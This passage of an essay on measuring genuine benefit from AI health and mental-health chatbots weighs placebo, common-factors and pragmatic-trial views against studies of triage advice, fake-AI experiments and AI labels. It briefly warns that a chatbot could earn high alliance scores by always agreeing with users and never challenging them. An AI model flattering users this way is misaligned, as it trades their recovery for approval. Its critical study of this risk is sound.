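The evidence doesn't support the exact percentages that writers sometimes quote. In a 1992 pie chart, Michael Lambert attributed 30% of improvement in therapy to common factors, 15% to expectation, 15% to specific techniques and 40% to events outside therapy. Cuijpers and colleagues call these figures rough impressions from the literature. An earlier meta-analysis by Cuijpers's group found similar shares, with 17% for specific techniques, but the group warns against trusting those too, because researchers' allegiance strongly affected the results. Such figures are not a sound basis for estimating how much of a chatbot's benefit comes from the relationship.

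### Which parts count as the placebo

The two views also disagree about what a placebo is. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum tried to clear up the vocabulary, which he calls "both confusing and obscure" in *The placebo concept in medicine and psychiatry* (1986). *Psychotherapy and Placebos* explains his solution using the antibiotic amoxicillin. In the theory of how amoxicillin works, its antibiotic formula is a characteristic feature, while the pill's colour and price are incidental. A treatment is a placebo for a given illness if none of its characteristic features helps with that illness, and placebo effects are the benefits of incidental features. Because this classification depends on the theory, a feature can be characteristic in one theory and incidental in another.

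It follows that psychotherapy is a placebo if its techniques are characteristic, its common factors are incidental, and the common factors produce all of the benefit. Someone who holds the contextual model can avoid this conclusion by denying that common factors are incidental, because in that model the relationship is part of how the treatment is supposed to help.

*Placebo Effects in Psychotherapy* rejects Grünbaum's framework as outdated because it predates most experimental research on placebos. That research has identified expectations and past learning as major causes of placebo responses, so the paper argues that they are no longer "incidental". This objection seems mistaken, because Grünbaum calls a feature incidental if the theory of the treatment doesn't count it as a cause of the benefit, even if researchers understand exactly how it works.

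Suppose two companies sell the same chatbot. The first says the chatbot treats low mood by teaching CBT exercises, so its warm tone is incidental and a fair sham should be just as warm. The second says the chatbot helps by being a kind and attentive listener. An equally warm sham would then contain the main ingredient, and the comparison would be like testing amoxicillin against another pill containing amoxicillin. Its sham should instead match the product in length, appearance and fluency and raise the same expectations beforehand, but respond without warmth. If the chatbot beat a warm sham by 2 points and an equally believable cold one by 4, the first company could claim a benefit of 2 points and the second a benefit of 4 for the same software.

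This is reasonable only if each company names the characteristic features before the trial. Otherwise, a company whose CBT exercises failed could claim afterwards that warmth was the treatment. There must also be a limit on what a company can name, because if it could count every expectation as part of the product, a useless chatbot with good advertising would pass.

Common-factors theorists group expectation with relationship because a therapist supplies both, but with an AI product the two can have different sources, and the notation Y(m, b) suggests how to separate them. When the chatbot writes the teacher a kind reply, or explains her low mood in a way that gives her hope, the help is an effect of m. If she feels hopeful because an advertisement promised her advanced AI, that hope is an effect of b, and a sham with the same advertisement would produce it too. The most defensible version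 of the view, at least for AI, gives the product credit for the warmth and hope that its conversation creates, but not for what the user believed beforehand.

Even then, the benefit may not be due to the large language model specifically. On the common-factors view, the same comfort from a simple script would be equally genuine.

### Alliance with chatbots

People report bonds with chatbots. According to *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* (2026), the first randomised trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot found an alliance comparable to that with a human therapist. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* (2026) identifies the chatbot as Therabot. It also describes a study of a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4, in which users rated feeling supported at about 9 out of 10 and the chatbot's empathy at 8.7.

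Some of this warmth must be in the text itself. Blease describes an experiment in which physicians rated ChatGPT's written answers to patients' questions as ten times more empathetic than physicians' answers. The raters did not know who had written each answer, so they could not have been responding to a belief about AI. (Experiments that label the same reply as human or AI test the effect of that belief separately.) But the raters were not patients, and their ratings do not show whether an empathetic answer helps patients recover.

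The real relationship is the hardest part of Wampold's model to apply to software because it requires each side to be genuine with the other. *Does Disclosure About the Common Factors Affect Laypersons' Opinions* quotes Wampold and his co-author Zac Imel as also calling for a therapist "who believes in the treatment". *A bridge, not a destination* (2026) accepts that chatbots sometimes match human therapists on the standard alliance questionnaire, but warns that users may be projecting human qualities onto a system that cannot return their feelings. A convincing appearance of understanding may be enough if patients benefit from feeling understood, but if they need a person who cares about them, a high score on the questionnaire is misleading.

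A high score might even be a bad sign. *From Alliance to Nexus* (2026) points out that a good alliance is not always harmonious. Therapists sometimes have to challenge patients, which can weaken the alliance for a while. A chatbot could avoid these low points and score well by always agreeing with its users and never asking anything difficult of them.

There is much less evidence on whether an alliance with a chatbot predicts recovery. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2026) reports a survey in which people with a stronger alliance used their chatbot more often, though not for longer at a time. But people can use a chatbot often without getting better.

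An older trial of internet programs for people with mild distress gives more reason for doubt. *Conceptual Invariance, Trajectories, and Outcome Associations of Working Alliance* (2022) compared programs with no human support, with text support and with video support. A stronger early alliance and faster growth in it predicted fewer symptoms with video support, but alliance had no consistent link with outcome in the other two groups. None of the programs was a conversational chatbot, so the finding may not apply to chatbots, though the program with no human support is the most similar to one. Wampold, by contrast, reports that alliance with a therapist who delivers treatment online predicts outcome as well as alliance in face-to-face treatment. The therapist's involvement could explain the difference.

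Even a strong correlation would not show that the alliance caused the improvement. The teacher might rate her chatbot highly because her mood had already lifted, or because she had high hopes from the start. People who dislike a chatbot may also stop using it before the final questionnaire. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* cites dropout as high as 96% from digital treatments without human guidance, and losing that many people could easily distort a correlation. Researchers also cannot check the result against a waiting list, because people on a waiting list have no chatbot to form an alliance with.

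Chatbots make it easier to test whether warmth itself helps people recover. A human therapist cannot switch off warmth and keep everything else the same, but researchers can have a language model give the same advice in a warm or neutral tone and randomly assign people to one version. Better recovery with the warm version would be evidence that warmth causes improvement, unless the neutral version seemed so cold that people stopped believing it could help.

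## The view that AI should be compared with what people would otherwise use

Supporters of the first two views disagree about which causes of an improvement should count. On the practical view, people choosing a tool do not need to settle this. A patient, an employer or a health service chooses between an AI product and a real alternative, and nobody offers them a sham. The useful comparison is therefore an open one, in which participants know what they are using and have the same hopes and doubts about it as they would in ordinary life.

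This standard is sometimes stricter than a matched sham. In the invented trial, users of the mood chatbot improved by 7 points, 2 more than the sham group. Suppose the researchers add a group that works through a popular self-help book and improves by 6. Compared with the book, the chatbot gets credit for only 1 point. For people whose only other option is to wait, it gets credit for 5.

### Explanatory and pragmatic trials

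The French statisticians Daniel Schwartz and Joseph Lellouch argued in 1967 that researchers often designed trials badly because they confused the purposes of explanatory trials, which test a hypothesis about how a treatment works, and pragmatic trials, which help someone choose between treatments.

Zwarenstein (2016), in *Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials*, retells their main example. Some cancer patients get radiotherapy alone, and others first spend 30 days on a drug meant to make the tumour more sensitive to it. To find out whether the drug has this effect, researchers should delay radiotherapy until day 31 in both groups, so that only the drug differs. But to find out which plan is better for patients, they should let the radiotherapy-only group start at once, because no doctor would make those patients wait for no reason. The early start is an advantage of the simpler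 plan, so it belongs in the comparison.

Schwartz and Lellouch treated belief in the same way. A placebo removes differences in belief from an explanatory trial, while in a pragmatic trial, Zwarenstein writes, the effects of belief are "simply absorbed as part of the intervention itself". Pragmatic researchers also include in their analysis the people who give up on a treatment. If half of a chatbot's users delete it in the first week, a health service that pays for it needs a result that includes them.

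The two purposes also require guarding against different mistakes. If two treatments work equally well, a doctor does no harm by recommending either, so Schwartz and Lellouch thought a pragmatic trial only needs to guard against choosing the worse one. This would cut the number of participants by more than half, though trial researchers have not adopted the idea. The approach would suit a choice between two chatbots at the same price, but not between a free one and an expensive one.

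Zwarenstein finds the same division in Paris in the 1780s, when Franz Mesmer said he could heal people with an invisible force called animal magnetism. Mesmer proposed an open comparison between his patients and those of orthodox doctors. A royal commission instead ran a blinded test and found no evidence that the force existed. Mesmer's patients might still have felt better than the doctors' patients, so that comparison could have favored him even if he was wrong about magnetism.

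*Should we reconsider the routine use of placebo controls in clinical research?* (Avins, Cherkin and colleagues, 2012) defends the pragmatic choice of comparing a treatment with usual care, using the example of an imaginary insomnia supplement. The supplement works no better than a placebo, but both work better than usual care. A doctor who compares the supplement with a placebo rejects it, while a doctor who compares it with usual care finds that it improves sleep and adopts it. Both trials are sound, but the second doctor's patients are better off.

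### One symptom and several alternatives

Suppose someone finds a lump and wonders whether to go to an emergency department, see a family doctor or leave it alone. How much an AI assistant helps with this decision depends on what the person would have done without it.

She might otherwise have relied on her own judgement. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, tested this in March 2024 with 600 people in Germany without professional medical training. Each person read one of 27 descriptions that real patients had written of their own symptoms, and chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to see advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, an app made for assessing symptoms, and asked them to choose again.

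| Correct choices | Before Ada | After Ada | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Emergencies | 63.6% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 90.9% |
| Doctor needed, but not urgently | 82.8% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Self-care enough | 13.1% | 36.9% | 16.3% | 8.1% |

Overall, participants did no better with ChatGPT's advice than with none, and clearly better with Ada's than with ChatGPT's. ChatGPT made people more cautious, so more of them wanted a doctor for complaints they could have treated at home. It may also have helped them recognise emergencies, but so few participants had an emergency case that neither increase in the emergency row is statistically significant. A worried patient might be more willing than the staff of a crowded clinic to accept some needless appointments in exchange for fewer missed emergencies.

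The comparison between Ada and ChatGPT is the stronger part of this trial because participants were randomly assigned to one or the other. The before-and-after comparison is weaker because the trial had no control group that reconsidered without advice. Participants also read a prepared answer instead of chatting, and they judged other people's symptoms. The ChatGPT of early 2024 is far behind current models, so the trial is more useful for its method than as evidence of what an assistant can do today.

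Error rates for an AI tool alone are hard to interpret without the alternative. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases suited to home care. The second figure sounds bad, but the Germans in Kopka's trial, before they got any advice, were wrong about more than 80% of the self-care cases. They were wrong about only around a third of the emergencies, so the first figure looks worrying even by comparison. (The two studies used different cases, so this is only a rough check.)

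People with a symptom rarely rely on their own judgement alone. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people and found that 98% looked up health information with search engines and 21% with chatbots. For most of them, the fair comparison was therefore with a search engine. Simmich, Ross and Russell (2025), in *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models*, made that comparison for a related task, finding health services and subsidies in Queensland. They randomly assigned 97 adults to use either Microsoft Copilot, an AI search tool, or Google. Copilot users scored 68.2% on average and Google users 65.9%. Copilot was clearly better on two of the eight tasks, and there was no clear difference on the other six.

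Despite these scores, participants were more willing to adopt Google, perhaps because they were used to it. Participants' beliefs about both products affect an open comparison, so it can favour a familiar tool as easily as an exciting new one.

Simmich and colleagues used a free version of Copilot. In their earlier tests, every paid AI search tool had been substantially more accurate than the free ones, so someone who already pays for a good assistant faces a different choice. For many people, the alternative to a new model is now an older one. Researchers can easily give both the same written cases, as in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), which covers models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. But a more accurate answer helps only if the user acts on it. In Kopka's trial, only 63 of the 170 people who first chose wrongly and then saw correct advice from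 Ada switched to the right choice.

Comparing AI with a professional requires choosing which professional. In *Is there a right control condition in mHealth trials?*, Priebe and Toelle (2019) discuss this choice for back pain apps. The best face-to-face treatment follows official guidelines and combines physiotherapy, psychological exercises and education, but few patients can get it. Priebe and Toelle suggest comparing an app with the care patients usually get, which is often worse. Even this comparison may be unfair to the app, because doctors who know they are being compared with it may read up on back pain and treat their patients better than usual.

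*The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, a registered Chinese trial, plans to randomly assign people to use either the chatbot DeepSeek or a search engine. It will compare the results with participants' first guesses, the model working alone and doctors' decisions.

### Novelty, marketing and honesty

Critics doubt that benefits from expectation last, and Avins and colleagues concede that researchers know little about how long placebo effects persist. The breakup chatbot's lead over surveys alone shrank by more than half between the first follow-up and the second, which critics could cite as support. But the chatbot's users kept their improvement and the survey-only group caught up, so fading novelty doesn't explain the smaller lead.

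Supporters of the practical view can reply that a trial should last as long as people will use the product. If the benefit fades, an open trial will show it, so researchers don't need to subtract the effect of expectation in advance. This works well for a drug that stays the same for decades, but less well for AI. Lopez-Alcalde, Wieland and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological Challenges in Randomized Controlled Trials of mHealth Interventions*, note that a health app may be obsolete by the time researchers publish their trial. A year-long trial of a chatbot could show whether its benefit lasts, but by then few people would still use that model.

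The benefit from expectation may also be larger for products that are advertised more. If a hospital compares two chatbots and patients know which one they are using, they may do better with the famous one because they have heard of it. Avins and colleagues acknowledge that companies would welcome comparisons with usual care, since these make it easier for a useless product to look good. They reply that patients who improve are better off no matter who profits, though the profit should make people suspicious.

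They also argue that medicine would correct itself if it adopted a placebo. Suppose a treatment called "obecalp" (placebo spelled backwards) beats usual care and becomes part of it. Researchers must then compare the next treatment with obecalp. If obecalp is only a placebo, they are running a placebo-controlled trial without knowing it, and any treatment with an effect of its own will beat obecalp and replace it.

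This works only if patients expect as much from the old treatment as from the new one. In AI, the latest model usually gets the most publicity, so one useless product could replace another on publicity alone. A buyer who wants to know which of two models is better should therefore hide their names from the people testing them, which is easy when both can run in the same interface. The critics are right on this point, and those who take the practical view need to adopt blinding from the explanatory approach.

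The hardest objection concerns honesty. If a clinic learns that its chatbot helps only because patients overestimate it, the clinic can keep the benefit only by leaving them misinformed. Avins and colleagues think that comparisons with usual care avoid this problem, because doctors who never find out that a treatment is a placebo are not lying when they recommend it. They even advise against adding a placebo group to such a trial, since the result could stop doctors from offering a treatment that helps. This defence is weak, because a company is not being honest with its customers if it avoids the one test that could show its product is only a placebo, even if it believes everything it tells them.

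A better answer would be an open-label placebo, which doctors tell patients is a placebo. If it still helps, doctors don't have to mislead anyone. Avins and colleagues cite data suggesting that placebo effects might not need deception, but say that it remains to be seen whether this is generally true. In trials of open-label placebos, participants know whether they got the placebo or nothing, so disappointment and politeness can both bias their ratings. People who volunteer to take something they know is a placebo may also be unusually hopeful.

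It is also unclear how this would carry over to AI. A developer might honestly tell users that an app has no working model but that people often feel better after using it. Users would then no longer believe that something intelligent is helping them, and that belief may have produced the benefit. Without it, the benefit might disappear, as the effect of expectations seemed to in the memory-training experiment.

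Reassurance can also be dangerous when people are deciding what to do about symptoms. If a chatbot dismisses a woman's chest pain when she needs an ambulance, she has not benefited, even if she feels better.

### Where the three views disagree

Much of the dispute depends on whether belief changes outcomes or only what people say about them. If believing in an AI helps people recover faster or solve more problems, supporters of the common-factors and practical views can count that as a real benefit. If belief only raises people's ratings, those supporters have much less reason to object to subtracting its effect.

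The views also differ on what it means when a chatbot's benefit shrinks because the control group gets something better than a waiting list. Under the matched-sham standard, the lost part was never due to the model. Common-factors theorists would ask whether the control was warm and believable enough to be a treatment itself. On the practical view, the loss matters only if people can get what the control group got. But if a simple sham app did as well as the chatbot, someone could offer it to the public, making it a real alternative.

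Finally, they differ in how far they rely on users' own reports. An open trial is safest when the outcome is hard to misreport. Zwarenstein describes an unblinded Italian trial of a clot-dissolving drug with 11,806 heart attack patients. Within 21 days, 10.7% of those who got the drug had died, against 13% of those who did not. Patients' hopes could hardly have distorted a count of deaths, but reports of mood can't be checked in this way. Avins and colleagues themselves recommend a placebo when biased reports are likely to give the wrong answer, and by that rule many trials of mood chatbots would need a sham.

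## Whether belief about an AI changes results when the system does not

Researchers can test whether belief changes outcomes or only what people report by giving everyone the same system and describing it differently to different groups. Some experiments use a sham AI that helps no one, so any average difference between groups estimates Y(0,1) − Y(0,0), the effect of belief alone. Others give everyone replies from a real model and tell some people that a human wrote them. Both kinds can measure expectations beforehand and ratings afterwards, but only some experiments also measure performance. So far, descriptions of an AI usually change expectations and often change ratings, but any effect on performance has been too small to detect clearly.

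### Fake help with word puzzles

In the first of their two word-puzzle experiments, Kosch and colleagues gave volunteers 20 scrambled words to solve, with 45 seconds for each. They recruited 369 people online and analysed 255, excluding the others mostly because they had misunderstood the instructions. They told one group that it would get no help, and a second that the puzzles would get easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers. They told a third group that an AI would read their heart rate and emotions through the webcam and adjust the difficulty to suit them. The webcam was on, but it recorded nothing, and all three groups got the same puzzles.

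Only the participants told the simpler story, that the system adjusted the difficulty after mistakes, expected to do significantly better than the unassisted group, and only they rated their performance significantly higher afterwards. They solved 71.1% of the puzzles, compared with 67.6% in the webcam group and 70.6% in the unassisted group, and neither fake system significantly changed the share solved. The puzzles did not get easier when this group made mistakes, so they could have noticed the deception, but they were still more likely than the unassisted group to say that the difficulty had adapted well.

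In the second experiment, Kosch and colleagues recruited 100 people and analysed data from 75. Each person attempted 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it, in random order. On average, participants predicted that they would solve 24.4 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without it. Afterwards, they also rated their performance higher with the AI, but they had solved 61.2% of the puzzles with it and 60.8% without it.

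Kosch and colleagues calculated that these scores were 7.7 times more likely if the fake AI had no effect than if it had one. But their calculation used a standard assumption about how large any effect would be, so it is mainly evidence against large effects. The statistics they report imply a 95% confidence interval from about 5 percentage points worse with the fake AI to about 6 points better, so a modest effect could easily have gone undetected.

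### Why expectations still correlated with scores

In the first experiment, people who expected to do better tended to solve more puzzles, with a correlation of 0.25. In the second, people who expected more from the AI session than from the other session also tended to do relatively better in it, with a correlation of 0.28. Kosch and colleagues see this as partial support for the idea that expectations affect performance. The AI story raised expectations but not scores, which may seem odd given these correlations.

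In the first experiment, skill could explain this. Someone who is good at word puzzles has reason to predict a high score, whatever help she gets. If an AI story makes everyone predict three more correct answers, the best solvers will still make the highest predictions and get the highest scores. The correlation stays the same although nobody solves any more puzzles. (The correlation was 0.40 in the webcam group and only 0.12 in the unassisted group, which might mean that belief in the webcam AI helped some people. But with groups of this size, the gap between the two correlations falls just short of statistical significance.)

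Skill cannot explain the second experiment as easily, because each person was compared with herself, but practice could. Participants made their second prediction after finishing the first session, so someone who was getting better at the puzzles would predict a higher score and also achieve one. Her expectations and her results would then both favour whichever condition came second, working with the AI or without it. The random order removes the effect of practice from the average difference between the AI and non-AI sessions, but practice can still create a correlation between expectations and results.

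Or the correlation could be partly causal. The AI story raised the predicted number of correct answers by 0.32 standard deviations. If the whole correlation of 0.28 were causal, the expected gain in performance would be 0.32 × 0.28 = 0.09 standard deviations, or about 2 percentage points. An experiment with 75 people could not reliably detect such a small gain, so Kosch and colleagues would probably still have found no significant difference in scores.

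### Fast decisions about letters

The best evidence that belief in an AI improves performance comes from a laboratory experiment with a much simpler task. In *AI enhances our performance*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) showed people a letter for a twentieth of a second and asked which of two similar letters, such as E and F, it was. Each person did this 400 times, 200 of them with an AI supposedly switched on. The researchers said the AI measured stress through electrodes on the fingers and adjusted the pace of the task, but the pace was random throughout.

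Kloft and colleagues also tried to create a nocebo effect. They told about half the participants that the system had improved earlier users' performance and reduced their stress, and told the others that it was unreliable and had worsened performance and increased stress. Averaged over estimates made before and after the task, the 64 people analysed credited themselves with about 142 correct answers out of 200 with the AI and 130 without it. The description they were given made no clear difference to this optimism.

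Participants also did slightly better when they thought the AI was on. Among the 58 people with usable results, the average response took 604 milliseconds with the fake AI and 611 without it, and accuracy was 90.1% compared with 89.4%.

To find out how this happened, Kloft and colleagues used a drift-diffusion model, a common tool in psychology for explaining fast choices between two options. The model treats deciding as gradually collecting noisy evidence. Suppose someone has glimpsed an E. Each bit of evidence moves her slightly toward answering "E" or "F", partly at random but more often toward the right answer. She responds once the evidence for one answer reaches a fixed threshold.

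The model has three main parameters. The drift rate, v, is how fast evidence for the correct answer builds up on average. The boundary separation, a, is the distance between the two thresholds, so a cautious person has a larger a. Non-decision time is how long it takes to see the letter and press the key. In a simple version of the model, which starts halfway between the thresholds and sets the amount of noise to 1, the first two parameters determine accuracy and average decision time:

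share correct = 1 / (1 + e^(−av))

decision time = (a / 2v) × tanh(av / 2)

The standard function tanh rises from 0 toward 1 as its input grows from 0. The table uses invented values that roughly reproduce the speed and accuracy of Kloft's participants, with a non-decision time of 0.2 seconds.

| | Drift rate v | Boundary separation a | Correct | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.5 | 1.5 | 90.5% | 605 ms |
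| Faster evidence | 1.6 | 1.5 | 91.7% | 591 ms |
| Less caution | 1.5 | 1.4 | 89.1% | 565 ms |

Collecting evidence faster improves both speed and accuracy, whereas becoming less cautious makes people faster but leads to more mistakes. Kloft's participants were both faster and more accurate with the fake AI, and in the model this improvement comes mainly from a higher drift rate, the rate at which they collected evidence. The model estimates also showed slightly more caution and a shorter non-decision time. Earlier research links confidence to the drift rate, so Kloft and colleagues suggest that believing in the AI may have made people more confident.

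The effect this explains may not exist. The difference in speed was only about 1%, with an effect size of 0.12. If that figure is the average difference divided by how much the difference varied between people, as its notation usually means, an ordinary test on 58 people's averages would give a t value of about 0.9. Researchers usually look for about 2. Kloft and colleagues got a clearer result by analysing more than 22,000 responses, but their statistical model for speed let people differ only in overall speed, not in how much the AI story affected them. Such a model can make us too confident that the effect applies to people in general. By comparison, participants got 23 milliseconds faster between the first half of the experiment and the second, probably from practice.

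The results also differed from Kloft and colleagues' prediction that the positive description would make people faster and less careful, and the negative one slower and more careful. If belief caused the improvement, it should have been larger among people who believed in the AI, but it was not. When asked after the experimenters revealed the deception, 27 of the 64 participants said they had fully believed in the system, 27 said they had been somewhat suspicious, and 10 said they had not believed in it. Perhaps some claimed to have been suspicious only because they did not want to look gullible. Or perhaps participants tried harder when the screen showed that the system being tested was active. Kloft and colleagues argue that participants were not just trying to please them, since people improved even after hearing that the AI would make them worse. This makes it unlikely that participants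 were trying to confirm the description, but they may still have wanted to perform well while the AI was supposedly on.

An online follow-up measured only expectations. All 90 people in the analysis read a negative description of the AI, and about half had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. People who weren't quizzed expected about 20 more correct answers with the AI than without it. Those who were quizzed expected only about 3 more, although they still thought they would be somewhat faster. So a negative description can lower expectations if people understand it, but this one lowered them only to around neutral. We therefore cannot learn much from the letter experiment about how negative expectations affect performance, because few of its participants seem to have had them.

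### A computer mouse with imaginary AI

von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, tested the same idea on a familiar device. AI washing means exaggerating how much AI a product contains. Some computer mice sold as "AI-assisted", for example, just have a button that opens a chatbot.

The researchers asked 28 students to click on targets of different sizes and distances with an ordinary office mouse. In one round, they described the mouse as ordinary. In another, they said a predictive AI was correcting jerky movements and speeding up long ones. In a third, they said an AI was also using signals from the student's body, and they had each student rest their left hand on a fake sensor. They staged a small technical error during setup to make the deception more believable. No student suspected the deception, even when an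 interviewer asked about it at the end.

The students expected much more from the AI versions. On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers meant better performance than in the other rounds, they gave both the predictive AI and the body-sensing AI 5.6, and the ordinary mouse 3.6. Their clicking performance did not differ detectably between the three versions. The main measure was throughput, which combines speed and accuracy by dividing the difficulty of each movement by the time it takes, so small and distant targets count for more. Throughput was 5.54 bits per second with the ordinary mouse, 5.57 with the predictive AI and 5.60 with the body-sensing AI. Error rates, in the same order, were 9.0%, 8.2% and 9.0%.

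The students also did not rate their workload or the mouse's usability significantly differently on standard questionnaires. In interviews, however, many described the mouse with predictive AI as "smoother" or "faster", and one liked not having to make such large hand movements. The interviews may have picked up an effect that the questionnaires missed. But the students had just heard that the AI would speed up their movements, so some may only have been repeating that.

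Von Felten and colleagues chose a sample of 28 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The experiment was more precise than this suggests for throughput, because people click in much the same way from one round to the next. The reported statistics imply that the body-sensing story changed throughput by between a 2% loss and a 4% gain. That range rules out the kind of improvement a buyer would care about, but not an effect of about 1%, like the one Kloft and colleagues reported. A study would need more than 500 people to have a good chance of detecting an effect size of 0.12.

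The results for workload are much less precise. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average workload score was 39.2 with the ordinary mouse and 35.7 with the body-sensing AI. The data are compatible with both no change and a drop of about 9 points, nearly a quarter of the original score. The experiment is good evidence that belief in an AI does not make people much better at clicking, but only weak evidence that it does not make clicking feel easier.

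### Describing a chatbot's motives

Belief has little room to change how a person clicks or recognises letters, but it has more room in a conversation. In an experiment reported in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (2023), Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and their colleagues told some users of a mental health chatbot that it cared about them, others that it was manipulative and others that it had no motives. All of them used the same chatbot. People who thought it had caring motives saw it as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective.

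Not everyone accepted the description they were given, though Pataranutaporn told ASU News (*Friend or foe?*) that the positive and neutral descriptions strongly influenced what people believed. Comparing people by belief is less reliable than comparing them by description, because people who already like chatbots may be quicker to believe that one cares and may rate it higher anyway.

Zewe reports in *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* that the descriptions also changed how people talked to the chatbot. Because the chatbot replies to what people write, two people using the same model can receive different help. Someone who thinks the chatbot cares may tell it more about her problem and get more useful advice, while someone who thinks it is manipulating her may give short answers and get generic replies.

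The effect of belief when a model is present, Y(1,1) − Y(1,0), includes any improvement in the model's replies that happens because a trusting user writes better messages. A sham that ignores what users write would miss that improvement. Whether it counts as an expectancy effect depends on the question being studied, because it begins with an expectation but is also real help that the user gets only from a working model.

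### Human and AI labels on the same reply

Researchers can keep the text fixed by showing people a single reply. *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants described an emotional situation and then read a response. An AI wrote every response, but the researchers told some participants that a human had. Those participants found the responses more empathetic and supportive. They also reported more positive emotions and fewer negative ones, so the label affected how they felt as well as how they judged the text.

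The difference came mainly from responses that expressed shared feeling and care. It is harder to believe a machine that says it feels sad for someone than one that says her disappointment makes sense. Rubin and colleagues also found that people who had been told a human wrote the reply rated it lower if they suspected the human had used AI. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of labels, because the researchers did not assign the suspicion. A reply that seemed cold may have made people suspicious, rather than suspicion making the reply seem cold.

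The main result held up with a newer model in Zhao's (2025) *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, a Stanford class project that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of GPT-4. Among 272 people, an AI label lowered empathy ratings with an effect size of 0.47, compared with 0.34 in the original. The effect was clearer for sharing feelings and wanting to help than for understanding. Suspecting a human of using AI made no significant difference this time, though the sample was too small to tell us much about that.

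Labels also seem to affect how people judge medical advice. In the first study of *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, about 1,050 people read advice labelled as coming from a human, an AI or a human using AI. Compared with the AI label, the human label raised ratings of empathy (effect size 0.27) and reliability (0.28), but did not affect how easy people found the advice to understand. Advice labelled as coming from a human using AI was rated no better than advice labelled as coming from AI alone.

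These experiments measure the label's negative effect but not the value of the text, because everyone reads the same kind of text. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) gave some people a message from an AI and others a message from a human, with a label that could be true or false. The AI's messages made people feel more heard than the human ones did, but people felt less heard when they believed a message came from AI. When the labels were true, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and people felt equally heard by AI and by humans, according to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*.

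This result has different implications under the three views of genuine benefit. On the matched-sham view, the AI's advantage when the label is the same should be credited to its text. On the practical view, the tie matters more, because honest companies tell users when they are talking to an AI. A common-factors theorist might say that feeling heard by a person is part of what helps, so a chatbot still lacks something even if its wording is better. A company could avoid the penalty by passing off its chatbot as human, but it would be deceiving users about what they valued.

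The penalty does not always cancel the AI's advantage. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports four experiments with 556 people, who preferred AI responses even when these were accurately labelled. The participants were judging replies to other people's problems, and perhaps it matters less whether anyone cares when the problem is not your own. However, the label can matter a great deal to outside raters too. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* describes a study in which people preferred the AI's therapy transcripts when they did not know who had written them. Once the researchers revealed the sources, the human transcripts scored higher for empathy, professionalism and even factual correctness, although the facts in them had not changed.

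### Nocebo effects of an AI label

A lower rating for a reply labelled as AI is a nocebo effect if people feel worse because they expect less from it. Rubin and colleagues come closest to showing this, because their participants reported worse emotions as well as lower opinions of the text. Many other experiments measure only opinions. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in which the label made headlines seem less accurate, whether they were true or false and whether a human or an AI had written them. Readers assumed that AI had produced the headlines with no human involved. Their lower ratings reflect reduced trust, which might be sensible if people have good reason to doubt unsupervised AI.

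Advertising can also make one AI seem worse than another. Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, asked 365 people in Britain to choose between two options for a short task. The options were presented as different language models, but both were OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. One had five stars for performance and the other three. Some participants also saw an energy label on which the three-star model did much better. The share who chose the three-star model was 4.7% without the energy label and 39.3% with it.

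Among people who saw the energy label, those who chose the three-star model were less satisfied than those who chose the five-star model (median 5.33 versus 6.00). They also rated the quality of its answers lower (median 5.00 versus 5.33). Both groups wrote about the same number of messages, of about the same length. Klesel and Messer conclude that low expectations made the same model seem worse.

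This is plausible, but the participants chose their own model, so the two groups may have differed from the start. People who care about energy use may be more critical of AI in general. The experimenters could have avoided this by assigning people to a model at random and telling them how many stars it had. They did randomize who saw the energy label, so if the low rating reduced satisfaction, average satisfaction should have been somewhat lower among everyone who saw the label than among everyone who did not. This check would be imperfect, because thinking about energy could make people enjoy AI less whichever model they use.

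There is less evidence that negative expectations harm performance. Kloft and colleagues cite an experiment in which people played a video game worse and enjoyed it less after being told it had a slow connection. That game had no AI, though, and Kloft and colleagues' own attempt to make people expect harm from an AI largely failed. Von Felten and colleagues found that average usability scores fell from 83.2 out of 100 for an ordinary mouse to 73.3 for a version with a fake body sensor. The difference was significant in one test but not in another that better suited the uneven data. The students also had to keep one hand still on the sensor, which could have annoyed them whatever they believed about it.

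Believing that support comes from AI can make people feel better. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, ran six studies with 3,341 people on support after minor unpleasant experiences, such as a rude remark. In the first two, participants reported better well-being when they believed the support came from an AI rather than a human. They were less afraid that the AI would judge them. This was true whether the human was a coworker or a stranger.

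In later studies, people talked to a real AI or a real human. They expected less empathy from the AI beforehand and were more likely to say afterwards that it had exceeded their expectations, which made its support seem more effective. These studies changed both the helper and the belief, so unlike the first two, they cannot isolate the effect of belief.

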